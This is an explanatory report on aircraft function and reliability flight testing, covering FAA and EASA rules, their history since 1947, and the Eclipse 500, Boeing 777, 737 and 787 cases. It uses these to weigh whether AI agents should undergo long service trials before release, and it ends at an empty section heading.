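# Function and reliability flight testing as a model for realistic trials of AI agents

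## What is function and reliability flight testing, and why do the rules require it?

Function and reliability testing is a phase of flight testing in which a manufacturer flies a nearly final aircraft for at least 150 hours, or in some cases 300, as though it were already in service. United States and European rules require this testing before the regulator approves the design of a new airliner or of many smaller aircraft. The testing is meant to give reasonable assurance that the aircraft is reliable and functions properly. The requirement dates from 1947, when American regulators concluded that new models were having too much trouble early in service.

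The same idea may be useful for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to complete tasks over many steps. Developers and buyers judge agents largely by their scores on short, fixed tasks. It is an open question whether they would learn anything more from having agents do ordinary work for a long period. The aviation rule is a good place to start, because regulators have had nearly eighty years to decide what this kind of testing is for and which aircraft need it.

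Before an aircraft can enter airline service, the regulator must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this under Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The applicant, normally the manufacturer, submits the design, test reports and calculations to show that the aircraft meets every applicable requirement. The FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. Once the design has a type certificate, the manufacturer can obtain a production certificate and then airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft.

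### Two purposes of flight testing

Section 21.35(b) of those rules gives flight tests two purposes, which call for different kinds of flying. The first is to determine whether the aircraft complies with the applicable requirements. The second is to check that the whole aircraft, including its parts and equipment, works properly and dependably, and for this the rule asks for "reasonable assurance".

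A compliance test checks one certification requirement, such as stopping distance, and the rules can specify its conditions in detail. Under the eCFR text, for several takeoff, landing and wind requirements for large airplanes, the applicant must measure the wind at a height of 10 metres or correct the reading to that height. This precision makes the result repeatable and lets the regulator compare it with a fixed limit.

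Function and reliability testing has no single limit of this kind. The FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-powered Airplanes* (2010), a notice that proposed widening the requirement, describes the testing as flying that simulates typical operations. A typical plan sets the number of takeoffs, landings and instrument approaches and includes flights at night, in rain, at high altitude and in hot, cold and humid air.

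An aircraft's brakes, for example, might do well in one kind of test and badly in the other. A test crew can show on a measured runway that the brakes stop the aircraft within the required distance, but the same brakes might drag or overheat during a week of short flights with brief stops between them. A stopping-distance test is unlikely to reveal these problems because the crew starts each run with the brakes in a known condition.

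The FAA says the safety goal of function and reliability testing is to find and reduce malfunctions that are "more than inconvenient nuisances" of the sort that crews put up with in normal operations. Such malfunctions do not necessarily breach any stated requirement. The FAA reasons that pilots dealing with a faulty system have less attention for flying, so a new model with many such faults is more dangerous than any one of them would suggest. It also expects the testing to reveal deficiencies that the engineering ground and flight tests missed.

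"Reasonable assurance" is a modest standard. Section 21.35 sets a minimum number of hours, but no maximum number of failures and no failure rate that the manufacturer must demonstrate. It leaves the FAA to decide which flight tests are necessary. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association, a trade body, teaches trainees that the applicant need not determine with "technical certainty" that the aircraft functions properly (ARSA, 2025).

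### Hours, order and exemptions

Section 21.35(f) sets the minimum at 300 hours for an aircraft with a turbine engine of a type not previously used in a type-certificated aircraft, and at 150 hours for all other aircraft. The 300-hour rule applies even though the new engines must already conform to their own type certificate, probably because an approved engine can still cause trouble once a manufacturer connects it to a particular airframe's fuel, air and control systems. For most applicants the minimum is 150 hours, since new designs commonly use an engine type that has already flown in an earlier aircraft.

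Before either kind of official flight test, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements and conforms to the type design, which rules out using an early prototype. It must also complete the necessary ground tests and give the FAA a report on its own test flights. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the manufacturer may not alter the aircraft between showing that it conforms and presenting it for test. Where practicable, the manufacturer must do the function and reliability flying on the same aircraft it used to show compliance.

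The FAA explains that the configuration entering function and reliability testing has already met "much, if not most" of the individual requirements for a type certificate, but the certificate comes only after the testing. In *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), the final rule that followed the 2010 proposal, the FAA accepts that some certification flying may count towards the 150 or 300 hours if the aircraft had met the preconditions at the time. Those preconditions matter because hours flown on an aircraft that the manufacturer later redesigns are weak evidence about the aircraft that customers will receive.

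Section 21.35(e) also requires the manufacturer to stop the tests if its pilot is unable or unwilling to make one of them, or if the manufacturer finds a failure to comply that could make further data meaningless or further flying unduly hazardous. The tests resume once the manufacturer has shown that it has corrected the problem. ARSA reminds its trainees that other failures to comply do not stop the programme.

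Gliders and low-speed airplanes of certification level 1 or 2 are exempt from function and reliability testing. CustomsMobile's *Certification of normal category airplanes*, an unofficial copy of the relevant section, defines level 1 as at most one passenger, level 2 as two to six, and low speed as operating limits of no more than 250 knots and Mach 0.6.

Some aircraft, including military surplus aircraft and imports, are also approved by routes that bypass section 21.35. For an import, the FAA can rely on the certification of the country responsible for the design. For the very light "primary category", the manufacturer certifies that it has done the tests needed to show that the aircraft is reliable and functions properly, but the rules don't set a fixed number of hours.

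Other regulators have similar rules. The British version, the CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests*, uses the same "reasonable assurance" wording. It exempts sailplanes, some balloons and airships, and aeroplanes of 2,722 kilograms or less. That weight limit equals 6,000 pounds, a figure that comes from the rule's American history. European regulators also publish guidance on how to run the programme.

### From the 1947 service test to the present rule

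The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the American airworthiness rules, introduced the requirement in 1947 as a "service test". According to the FAA, a related rulemaking in the Federal Register of 13 February 1947 referred to a study of accidents and maintenance problems in then-recent models. The study showed that new aircraft can have extensive difficulties when they first enter service. New aircraft were more likely to have accidents caused by mechanical malfunctions of troublesome components. The Board decided that tests specifically for reliability and proper functioning, before type certification, would probably prevent such accidents. On 29 March 1947 it stated the purpose of the service test in almost the same words that section 21.35 uses today.

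It is hard to judge the size of the early risk from the FAA's account, which contains no accident counts. But operators had in effect been doing the reliability testing themselves, with passengers on board, so the Board required part of that testing before approval.

Three years later, on 15 December 1950, the Board exempted from the requirement airplanes with a maximum weight of 6,000 pounds or less, which it expected people to use mainly as personal aircraft. The Board wrote that experience seemed to show that the rule placed "a burden upon the manufacturers not commensurate with the safety gained". This reasoning did not depend on small aircraft being free of early faults. According to the FAA, the typical small civil aircraft of the period had a single piston engine of less than 300 horsepower and weighed less than 3,000 pounds. When the government reorganised the airworthiness rules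 in 1964 and 1965, the requirement and its exemption moved to section 21.35.

The conditions that had justified exempting airplanes of 6,000 pounds or less had changed by the 2000s, when manufacturers were designing jets below that weight. The FAA observed that an airplane below the limit could now be more complex than some airliners of the 1960s. In 2004 it announced that it would require function and reliability testing of future small jets through special conditions, which are extra requirements written for a design with novel features. It applied such a condition to a small Cirrus jet in August 2010. By then the early service problems of the Eclipse 500, another small jet, had persuaded the FAA to change the general rule. The final rule of 18 October 2011 extended the requirement to all turbine-powered airplanes of 6,000 pounds or less but left piston airplanes of that weight exempt.

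Only five commenters made substantive comments on the proposal, but their objections concerned the purpose of the rule. The aircraft manufacturer Cessna repeated the argument of 1950 almost word for word. It wrote that 150 hours of this flying would be unlikely to reveal anything that proper certification tests had missed in a simple, well-developed airplane fitted with a reliable, well-developed turbine engine. The FAA replied that the objectors had supplied no data, and that it expected the benefits to be at least three to six times the costs. The FAA based that estimate on the avoided cost of a single defect in the Eclipse 500. The estimate is reasonable evidence that the testing can pay for itself on a new design, but it does not really address Cessna's example of a mature airplane with a mature engine.

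Other objections concerned which airplanes the requirement should cover. The consulting firm Aero-Cert and an individual commenter thought this should depend on an airplane's performance and intended use rather than its type of engine. Cessna suggested considering the scope of the project, including the number of complex integrated systems. The FAA agreed that complexity might be an appropriate criterion, but it expected that agreeing on what counts as a complex integrated system would be very difficult, and it did not want to delay the rule. The individual commenter also suggested that the Eclipse problems were those of an inexperienced company. The FAA answered that the applicant's level of expertise is not a factor in the requirement.

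The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced many detailed requirements for small airplanes with performance-based ones. It also changed the exemption again, to the present one based on passenger seats and speed. A slow turboprop with six passenger seats, which the 2011 rule covered, is now exempt again, but a small jet that exceeds either of the two speed limits needs the testing. Over the decades, regulators have decided which aircraft need the testing by using weight, engine type, seating and speed, which partly stand in for complexity and are easier to measure.

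### AI agents and the question of ordinary use

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when combined with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, a small firm might have an AI agent process its employees' travel expenses. The agent opens an email, reads the receipt, compares the amount with the firm's limit and enters it in the accounting software. If a receipt is missing, it writes to the employee. The model can do these things only because the scaffold gives it access to the mailbox and the accounts, a file of notes on earlier claims, and the firm's expenses policy. The same model may behave differently in a different scaffold, so a test result applies only to that combination of model and scaffold.

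A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically, that evaluators use to score and compare agents. For the expenses agent, it might consist of 200 prepared claims with known correct entries. If a program checks the agent's entries and finds 188 correct, the agent scores 94 per cent. The firm can compare two agents on identical claims, and a developer can see whether a new version has improved. A benchmark is like a compliance test in that someone has decided in advance what to check and how, but a compliance test has a pass mark set in law and a benchmark usually has none.

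Now suppose the firm uses the agent for two months. An employee submits the same receipt twice, three weeks apart. An update to the accounting software rearranges a form. The travel policy changes mid-month, while claims under the old policy are still arriving, and the file of notes fills up with exceptions that no longer apply. The 200 prepared claims may include none of this, and some of it cannot arise if every claim starts from a clean copy of the system. The score of 94 per cent is therefore poor evidence of whether the agent would cope.

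For AI agents, the counterpart of function and reliability testing would be a service trial, in which a fixed version of an agent does routine work for weeks under observation before general release. No AI rule appears to require one, and the use of such a phase for aircraft does not by itself show that agents should undergo one. The case for a service trial depends on what ordinary use would add to test scores, and on whether that would be worth the time and money.

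## How is a function and reliability programme flown, counted and reported?

The rules set a minimum of 150 or 300 hours for function and reliability testing but leave how those hours are flown to guidance. The European guidance is brief, and its British copy, the CAA's *GM 21.A.35(b)(2) Objective and Content of Function and Reliability Testing*, is only a few short paragraphs. The fullest account is *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024), a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) memorandum advising makers of a new class of aircraft, many of them electric, that take off and land vertically. The memorandum is not binding, and its numerical limits apply only to that class. But it also describes what makers of helicopters and aeroplanes already do, so much of it probably applies to airliners too.

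### Planning and flying the programme

The manufacturer first submits a detailed test programme to the regulator. The CAA expects to agree the details before testing begins. Where possible, it also wants the manufacturer to define the test conditions with an operator, who may know things the design office does not, such as how long the aircraft will stand between flights. The objective is to expose the aircraft to the variety of uses likely in routine service, including training. EASA intends the testing to be the last certification activity before the aircraft enters service.

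Most of the evidence comes from one "main aircraft", typically a production model in close to its final configuration. The manufacturer flies it on a continuous schedule, as though it were in service. For an air taxi, this might mean a day of short hops between several landing sites, with stops to recharge. EASA asks that flight lengths match the intended use. The schedule matters because some faults develop only over many flights, and concentrating the hours on one aircraft gives them time to appear.

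EASA's rules on batteries follow the same reasoning. The manufacturer should replace the main aircraft's batteries only when the maintenance instructions call for it. If a battery has to be replaced early, the new one should be similarly aged. Otherwise the manufacturer could keep fitting fresh batteries and learn little about how the aircraft performs with old ones. EASA also wants to agree a minimum number of charge and discharge cycles.

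The programme should cover a representative range of weather and landing sites, and include some simulated abnormal conditions as well as routine flying. For the "basic" category, the less demanding of its two categories of vertical take-off aircraft, EASA adds that the manufacturer should choose these abnormal conditions according to the probabilities it estimated for them during certification. This keeps the simulated conditions roughly in proportion to what operators will meet.

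Manufacturers often include customer demonstrations, pilot training and flights in which operators take part directly in the programme. EASA asks for an operator's own pilots and maintenance crews where possible. Test pilots know the aircraft well and may work around an awkward procedure without noticing it, whereas a newcomer is more likely to follow the manual as written.

The mechanics, too, follow the proposed maintenance manuals, and the manufacturer records any work the aircraft needs beyond the routine tasks in them. The flying therefore tests the manuals as well as the aircraft. If mechanics keep having to tighten a fitting that the manual lists for yearly inspection, either the fitting or the manual needs to change.

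### Counting the hours

EASA counts flight time from when the crew powers on the lift or thrust units until the units stop, so some time on the ground counts. In the "enhanced" category, which covers aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over towns, the programme should last at least 150 flight hours. The manufacturer should fly at least 75 of these on the main aircraft. No more than 30% of the hours, or 45 hours, may come from flights it made to develop the aircraft or to show compliance with particular requirements. In the basic category this limit is 50%.

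Manufacturers typically propose to reduce the hours counted from these development and compliance flights by 20% to 50%, because the aircraft differed from the final design and the flights differed from normal operation. EASA must also agree that the flights were close enough to operational ones to count.

Suppose a manufacturer has 60 hours of suitable development flying and agrees a reduction of 40%. The flying counts as 36 hours (60 × 0.6), which is within the 45 allowed (30% of 150). If the manufacturer flies the remaining 114 hours as dedicated testing, it will have flown 174 hours to be credited with 150. With a reduction of 50%, the same 60 hours would count as only 30. With 20%, they would count as 48, and the manufacturer could use only 45 of them. This calculation applies the 30% limit after the reduction, which seems the natural reading because EASA expresses the limit as a share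 of the required hours. EASA gives no formula for choosing a figure between 20% and 50%, so the result depends on how well the manufacturer can justify the differences.

An enhanced-category aircraft needs another 150 hours of operation if it has new technology with safety-critical functions, or engines of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before. With EASA's agreement, the manufacturer may run these hours on an integration bench, a ground rig that represents the aircraft's systems as installed. The bench may be a complete aircraft tied to the ground. The manufacturer should use the same bench and test specimen throughout, presumably for the same reason that it concentrates the flying on one aircraft.

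The resulting total of 300 hours matches the older minimum for new turbine engines, but the older rule, as the CAA publishes it, requires all the hours to be flight tests. EASA's memorandum allows half the total to take place on the ground, but it also extends the longer programme to new technology other than engines. Hours from an ordinary engine endurance test usually can't replace development or compliance flying, because the engine runs alone on a test bed.

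Under an amendment to the European rules that was due to take effect in May 2025, the testing of aircraft such as these must last at least 150 hours, and longer if EASA finds it necessary.

### Recording what happens

The manufacturer logs every flight, recording the date and time, aircraft, crew, flight time and purpose, along with any maintenance before or after the flight. The log also describes any malfunction, anomaly or other difference from expected behaviour, so the crew should report a warning light that goes out by itself as well as a pump that fails. The manufacturer keeps a similar record for time on a test bench.

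At the end, the manufacturer analyses these records to assess whether the design, the flight manual or the maintenance instructions need to change. Its report must also justify every difference between the aircraft it flew and the final design. The report needs EASA's acceptance, but EASA sets no limit on malfunctions, and neither does the American rule. EASA also does not specify how many hours the manufacturer must repeat after a design change.

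In the United States, the regulator observes the flying more closely. The FAA's order *Type Certification* (2005), amended in 2023 by *Order 8110.4C CHG 7*, describes its inspectors' duties. At each stop, an FAA manufacturing inspector monitors the cabin installations, maintenance and refuelling. The inspector checks critical parts as far as possible at each landing, and confirms that the aircraft conforms to the approved data and that its weight and balance figures are accurate.

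The inspector also keeps a record of the inspections and demonstrations, obtains the manufacturer's maintenance records and passes the findings to an FAA flight test engineer for a consolidated report. The FAA therefore has its own observations to compare with the manufacturer's account. Its flight test guide for airliners, *AC 25-7D* (2018), also has an appendix on function and reliability tests.

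### The Boeing 787 and Boeing's newest aircraft

Boeing reached this phase with the 787 in 2011. Aviation Week reported in *Dreamliner enters final phase of testing* that this was the last part of flight testing before certification, and that Boeing hoped to deliver the first aircraft to the Japanese airline ANA that August or September. Scott Fancher, who managed the 787 programme, described a plan to complete both the required hours and a set of test points, which are specific things for the crews to check.

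Boeing combined this flying with demonstrations for extended operations (ETOPS), in which a twin-engined aircraft flies more than 60 minutes from a suitable airfield. Crews showed that the 787 could divert safely, including over long distances with one engine shut down. The programme covered only the version with Rolls-Royce engines. Boeing planned a separate programme for the General Electric version, which was still in certification testing. The different engines required new evidence even though the two versions shared an airframe. The 787 later had battery failures in service, so completing the phase did not rule out serious faults.

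Boeing's practice with its newest aircraft is less clear. Aerospace Testing International reported in July 2026 that Boeing had finished certification flight testing of the 737-10, the largest 737 MAX, after 976 flights and more than 2,060 hours on three aircraft. The FAA certified it on 20 October, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*. Neither report mentions a function and reliability phase. Boeing may have included one in the total, and 150 hours would be about 7% of it. The FAA may also have asked for less because the 737-10 shares so much with aircraft already in service.

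The 777-9, a much larger aircraft with new GE9X engines, had probably not completed the phase by November 2026. Earlier that year the FAA approved another stage of certification flying (Military Aerospace, *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*). In June the timing of the aircraft's ETOPS testing was still unknown (Aviation Week, *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*). In September Dexter (2026), in the Russian news report *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году*, blamed the engines for the delay and wrote that testing was moving into 2027. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported another delay to certification. None of these reports mentions function and reliability testing, but it normally comes last.

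### Replacing airline experience on the Boeing 777

The FAA has traditionally wanted evidence from airline service as well as from tests before approving long overwater flights. It generally bars twin-engined airliners from flying more than an hour from a suitable airport without specific authorisation. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise its requirements for the Boeing 777, describes the usual route to approval. An aircraft normally became eligible to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport after its engines had run for 250,000 hours in service across the world fleet. It could fly up to 180 minutes away after at least a year of reliable 120-minute operation.

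Boeing wanted the 777 to have 180-minute approval as soon as it received its type certificate, before it had carried any airline passengers. In 1994 the FAA issued special conditions that made this possible. They required Boeing to design the aircraft for reliability, apply the lessons of earlier models, complete extra tests without significant failures, and run a system for tracking and correcting problems once the aircraft was in service. The FAA considered none of these measures sufficient by itself, but it accepted them together as a substitute for airline experience.

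The extra tests had a similar purpose to function and reliability testing, as the FAA pointed out, but they were much longer. For each of three engine types, Boeing and the engine maker ran the engine and its associated systems through 3,000 cycles on the ground, and a 777 with those engines made 1,000 flights. The FAA expected no significant failures. It reasoned that a serious design fault was so unlikely to appear on one test aircraft that even one such failure would suggest the design was unsuitable. It also accepted that it would need far more data to establish the aircraft's true reliability.

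The 777 did well in service. None of the three engine types had an in-flight shutdown in at least its first year, and shutdown rates later peaked at 0.016 to 0.021 per 1,000 engine hours, around the permitted limit of 0.02. But significant design problems emerged in every engine type after approval. The FAA reviewed the ground tests and concluded that a more thorough inspection of the test engines could have revealed most of these problems. The engine makers had taken the engines apart and noted the condition of the affected parts, but had classed it as a minor deviation from normal. Nobody had been required to work out what would happen if the condition got worse. More test hours would not necessarily have corrected this failure of analysis.

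The FAA therefore proposed in 2003 to require a complete teardown inspection after the ground test and an analysis of anything abnormal. It also proposed replacing the 1,000 flights with a demonstration of long flights to varied airports, including diversions on one engine, and letting Boeing use more than one aircraft. Only 91 of the original 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more, so the programme was poorly suited to finding faults that develop in cruise, such as trapped water freezing. A ground test at sea level was unlikely to find those faults either.

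The FAA also drew on its experience with the 737 Next Generation. Boeing had taken many of the same measures for that aircraft as for the 777 but had not made the 1,000 flights. Function and reliability testing included 61 ETOPS flights with three 180-minute diversions on one engine. Southwest Airlines crews and mechanics took part in a separate 50-flight demonstration. None of this testing revealed a significant design problem in the propulsion system.

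The fleet then accumulated about 30,000 engine hours in service before its first in-flight shutdown, in May 1998. There were five more by the end of July, and the shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, above the 0.05 permitted for 120-minute operation. The FAA concluded that it could not have expected a 1,000-flight test to find these faults when the first 30,000 hours of service had not.

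This is why the FAA regarded problem tracking as the "catch-all" for design flaws that the tests missed. But tracking was of limited help on the 737, whose fleet accumulated hours so quickly that new problems appeared before Boeing and the engine maker could correct the known ones. The FAA held back the approval until the problems were under control, about a year after the aircraft entered service. It observed that for an aircraft with a high production rate, waiting for service experience might cost the manufacturer less than trying to win early approval.

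### Airlines' proving flights

An approved aircraft still has to work with a particular airline's crews, procedures and airports. United States rules therefore require proving flights in addition to the certification tests. The eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires at least 100 hours of them for an airplane of a type not yet proven in a given kind of operation, including a representative number of flights into airports along the route. Crews must fly 10 hours at night. The FAA can reduce the total, but not the night hours, if it finds a satisfactory level of proficiency, which suggests that the flights are largely a test of the airline.

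Each airline must also normally fly at least 50 hours of proving flights for every kind of operation it plans for each type of airplane. A substantial alteration to the airplane, such as a different type of engine, normally requires another 50 hours. The airline may carry mail and other cargo on proving flights with the FAA's approval, but the only passengers allowed are people needed for the test and those the FAA designates.

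## What has this testing found, and what has it missed?

Function and reliability testing seems best at finding faults that ordinary flying brings out within a few hundred hours, such as tyres that wear too fast. It is much less likely to find a fault that appears only in an unusual set of circumstances. Most of the public evidence comes from one small jet, the Eclipse 500, because its problems led to a federal investigation and a hearing in Congress.

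### The Eclipse 500's voluntary programme

The Eclipse 500 is a six-seat, twin-engined jet. Its manufacturer, Eclipse Aviation, was a new company that had never taken an aircraft through certification. Eclipse designed the jet for a single pilot, who controls the landing gear, cabin pressure and electrical systems through one computer system. The jet weighed less than 6,000 pounds, so the rules of the time exempted it from function and reliability testing. If it had been heavier, Eclipse would have had to fly it for 300 hours, because its engines were a new type.

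Eclipse volunteered to fly 200 hours, half before the FAA issued the type certificate and half after. The FAA's *Special Certification Review* (2008), written by a team that had no part in the original approval, reports that Eclipse finished the first 100 hours on 29 September 2006 and that the FAA certified the jet the next day. In *FAA's Certification of the Eclipse EA-500 Very Light Jet*, Scovel (2008), the Department of Transportation's inspector general, told Congress that Eclipse flew these hours in the two weeks before certification. He called them a condition of the certificate, whereas the review team called them voluntary.

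The flying revealed many faults. The table below gives Scovel's counts of six problems. The first column covers joint flying by FAA and Eclipse pilots before certification, apparently the same 100 hours. The second covers service difficulty reports, which charter operators must send to the FAA when certain failures occur.

| Problem | Joint flying before certification | Service difficulty reports, June 2007 to July 2008 |
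|---|---|---|
| Air data computer failures | 20 | 1 |
| Flap failures or failure messages | 18 | 1 |
| Screens blanking or freezing | 10 | 1 |
| Autopilot failures | 7 | 3 |
| Unexpected stall warnings | 4 | 2 |
| Disagreeing airspeed readings | 1 | 13 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the hours flown differ and operators don't report every minor malfunction. Even so, most problems that were common before certification became rare in service, and the one problem that had hardly appeared became the most common.

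This is partly because Eclipse corrected much of what the early flying had revealed. It traced the flap messages to software, gave pilots a procedure for handling them, and later revised the software. Errors in two systems that supply flight data caused the screen problem, in which a pilot's display could reset for about 15 seconds. Eclipse issued a correction in January 2007, nearly four months after certification.

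An error in the manuals caused the stall warnings. The published approach speeds were too low for some flap settings, so pilots who followed the manual flew too close to a stall. Eclipse changed the speeds in December 2006, before it delivered any aircraft.

The 100 hours of flying had therefore produced useful evidence, but almost no time remained to act on it before the FAA issued the certificate. The review team found that the FAA had set no criteria for passing because it did not regard the flights as a requirement. In December, FAA pilots evaluating the jet for operational use still found that the flaps failed about once in ten attempts to move them.

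In *FAA Aircraft Certification*, senior FAA officials Sabatini and Hickey (2008) defended the decision at the same hearing, arguing that an applicant who meets the minimum standards is legally entitled to a certificate and that the FAA may not demand more. For an exempt jet, those standards did not include the reliability finding in section 21.35, so the FAA probably had no clear ground to withhold the certificate over repeated flap messages if the pilot could still land safely. If the requirement had applied, the same 18 flap faults would have counted directly against "reasonable assurance" of reliability.

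Scovel thought the FAA should have been more careful with a new company and so much new technology. He also pointed out that the FAA had made certifying the jet by September 2006 one of its performance targets, which may have made it less vigilant.

### Trouble in service

The review team examined 85 service difficulty reports from July 2007 to May 2008. The reports concerned 28 aircraft, 27 of which belonged to DayJet. The largest groups were 13 reports of disagreeing airspeed readings, 11 of trim problems, eight of brake problems and six of tyre failures. The team concluded that most of the 85 resulted from poor reliability, which function and reliability testing is meant to find, and not from any breach of the minimum standards.

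The FAA also issued six airworthiness directives (orders to correct an unsafe condition) for the jet in the year to November 2008. Eclipse had delivered about 235 aircraft by then. The reports don't give a failure rate, because the team did not compare them with hours flown. The reports are also incomplete. Private owners did not have to file them, and the FAA office that oversaw charter flying knew of many autopilot component failures that nobody had entered in the system.

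The airspeed problem shows how much the test location can matter. An aircraft measures its airspeed with a pitot probe, a small tube that faces the oncoming air. FAA rules require moisture to drain from the system, but the Eclipse probe had no drain. The FAA had accepted Eclipse's argument that a heater would dry the probe instead.

Eclipse did most of its certification flying in clear weather and a dry climate, around Albuquerque, New Mexico. When pilots took the jet to humid places such as Florida, water collected in the probe and froze. The review team reported that no airspeed disagreements had occurred during certification flying, while Scovel counted one. In June 2007 the FAA restricted the jet to flights in good visibility with two pilots, and in February 2008 it lifted the restriction for aircraft with a modified probe. Eclipse later introduced another probe for flight in icing conditions,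 but water froze in a different part of it.

Eclipse probably missed this fault less because it flew too few hours than because it flew them in the wrong climate.

### The FAA's judgement on seven problems

In its 2010 proposal to extend the requirement to small jets, the FAA considered whether a full programme would have found seven of the jet's problems. It assumed the programme would add 150 or 300 hours of simulated service in various environments and locations. It judged that this flying might have revealed five: pitch and rudder trim, moisture in the pitot system, engine surges, brakes and tyres. It thought the other two, the autopilot's sensitivity to turbulence and a flaw in the software that interprets throttle position, were less likely to appear.

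The FAA estimated a probability only for the moisture fault, which it considered the most likely of the five to be discovered. Its estimate was 0.7 to 0.75.

Several of the five problems developed with use. For example, hard carbon built up on fixed vanes inside the engines and eventually caused surges, which are sudden disturbances of the airflow. A short test flight with clean vanes would not have revealed this.

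The tyres also wore out quickly. Pilots told Scovel's investigators that Eclipse had designed the jet for grass and dirt strips, and that its soft tyres did not last on paved runways. The landing gear leaned slightly inwards, so the tyres wore unevenly. The pitch and rudder trim, which spares the pilot from holding constant pressure on the controls, depended on small electric actuators that seem to have been unreliable. Such parts have a fair chance of failing during a programme that keeps one aircraft busy for weeks.

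The moisture and brake problems depended on exposure to ordinary conditions. A probe that cannot drain will collect water if the aircraft flies often enough in rain and humid air. The brakes had no power assistance and were very sensitive to air left in the hydraulic lines by poor bleeding. Eclipse's maintenance manual contained a procedure that prevented the problem if mechanics followed it properly. The company's own mechanics might do so every time, but an operator's mechanics might miss steps when working to a schedule.

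On 5 June 2008, an Eclipse 500 was approaching Chicago Midway airport when its engines went to maximum power and the pilots could not reduce it. After consulting the emergency procedures, they shut down one engine, but the other then dropped to idle and did not respond to the throttle. They landed safely, and neither they nor their two passengers were hurt. A throttle assembly had failed after only 238 hours of use. When FAA engineers re-examined the engine control software, they found flaws in its logic that Eclipse should have resolved before certification.

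The flawed logic presumably had no effect until the throttle assembly failed, so hundreds of normal flights would not have revealed it. Suppose a fault appears only when two independent conditions occur together, and each occurs on one flight in 50. Both will occur on about one flight in 2,500, so a programme of 150 one-hour flights will probably end before the fault appears. Engineers can look for such faults without waiting for both conditions to occur in flight, by inspecting the software or feeding it false signals on the ground.

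The FAA's judgement on the autopilot is less convincing. Callers to a safety hotline had told the agency that the autopilot often disconnected even in light turbulence. Scovel also counted seven autopilot failures before certification, though he does not give their causes. Light turbulence is common, so a full programme in varied weather might well have revealed the disconnections.

Five out of seven is not an estimate of the share of faults that the testing finds. The agency made all of these judgements afterwards, when it already knew which faults had appeared and was arguing for a new rule. Nobody flew a full programme on an unmodified Eclipse 500 to see which faults would appear. The seven problems also leave out others, such as leaking engine fire extinguishers.

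The judgement is especially uncertain for the trim problems, because Eclipse had given the FAA's review team no rigorous analysis of their cause. The team attributed a separate problem with roll trim to small manufacturing variations in the wings and ailerons. A programme that concentrates its hours on one aircraft could easily miss a fault that varies between aircraft.

In the final rule, the FAA called the shortcomings of Eclipse's voluntary programme "direct empirical evidence" for the benefits of the testing. This seems too strong. Eclipse had undertaken 200 hours of testing, and a sceptic could cite the same case as evidence that such testing leaves many faults for customers to find. The case better supports the narrower conclusion that testing does little for customers if the manufacturer flies in a dry climate, finishes the day before certification and has no criteria to meet.

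### Would a proven design reveal anything new?

The Eclipse 500 was a new design from a new company and had a new engine, so its troubles are weak evidence against Cessna's objection, which was about mature airplanes with proven engines.

In its proposal, the FAA noted that failures during the testing occasionally force manufacturers to fly more than the minimum, and it estimated the average extension at 10%, or 15 hours in a 150-hour programme. The testing therefore sometimes reveals problems that earlier tests missed and that are serious enough to prolong it. The FAA did not say whether this had happened with any modest development of an older aircraft, which is the case Cessna had in mind.

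The 737 Next Generation is closer to Cessna's example, since Boeing developed it from an established airliner. Its testing found no propulsion faults, as Cessna would have predicted, but later engine shutdowns show that it had missed some. Cessna is probably right that 150 hours would find little after a minor change to a proven aircraft, but a clean result would also be weak evidence that the aircraft had no new faults.

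### The Boeing 787's batteries

In August 2011, Boeing announced that the 787 with Rolls-Royce engines had completed the flight tests required for its type certificate (Boeing, 2011). Programme manager Scott Fancher said the company was very pleased with how the aircraft performed during a month of function and reliability and extended-operations testing. By then, seven aircraft had flown more than 4,800 hours in about 1,700 flights, according to AIN's *Boeing Finishes 787-8 Type Certification Tests* (2011). NYCAviation reported that Boeing had also taken one to Japan, where the airline ANA flew it on actual routes.

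On 7 January 2013, a mechanic at Boston's Logan airport opened an equipment bay on a parked Japan Airlines 787 and found a battery on fire. The passengers and crew had already left. Nine days later a battery of the same model failed on an ANA flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Regulators grounded the world's 787s for almost four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe blames Boeing and FAA for 787 Dreamliner battery fire* (2014).

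The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Boston fire, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), compares the failures with Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent, or release its hot contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. Cells vented in both incidents, before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours in service.

That is at least one failure for every 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate, although two events allow only a rough estimate. At that rate, a 300-hour programme would have had only about a 1% chance of producing a failure, and Boeing could easily have flown all 4,800 test hours without one.

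The Boston fire began when a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells made that cell overheat, and the overheating spread to the other seven. At the factory, investigators found that the manufacturing process could leave debris or wrinkles inside a cell, either of which could lead to a short circuit, and that inspectors could not reliably detect these defects. Because only some batteries may have such a defect, the few on a test aircraft give little information about the rest.

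Ground tests and analysis had a better chance of revealing the danger, but both had gaps. GS Yuasa, which made the battery, had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service, and the version it tested differed from the final design. Boeing had not considered that a short circuit in one cell could spread to the others. FlightGlobal quotes the board's conclusion that Boeing failed to design for the worst effects of a short circuit, and that the FAA failed to catch this during certification.

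Boeing designed its remedy to work even if some short circuits still occurred. The company changed the battery to limit the spread of overheating, enclosed it in stainless steel and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft.

### The record on other aircraft

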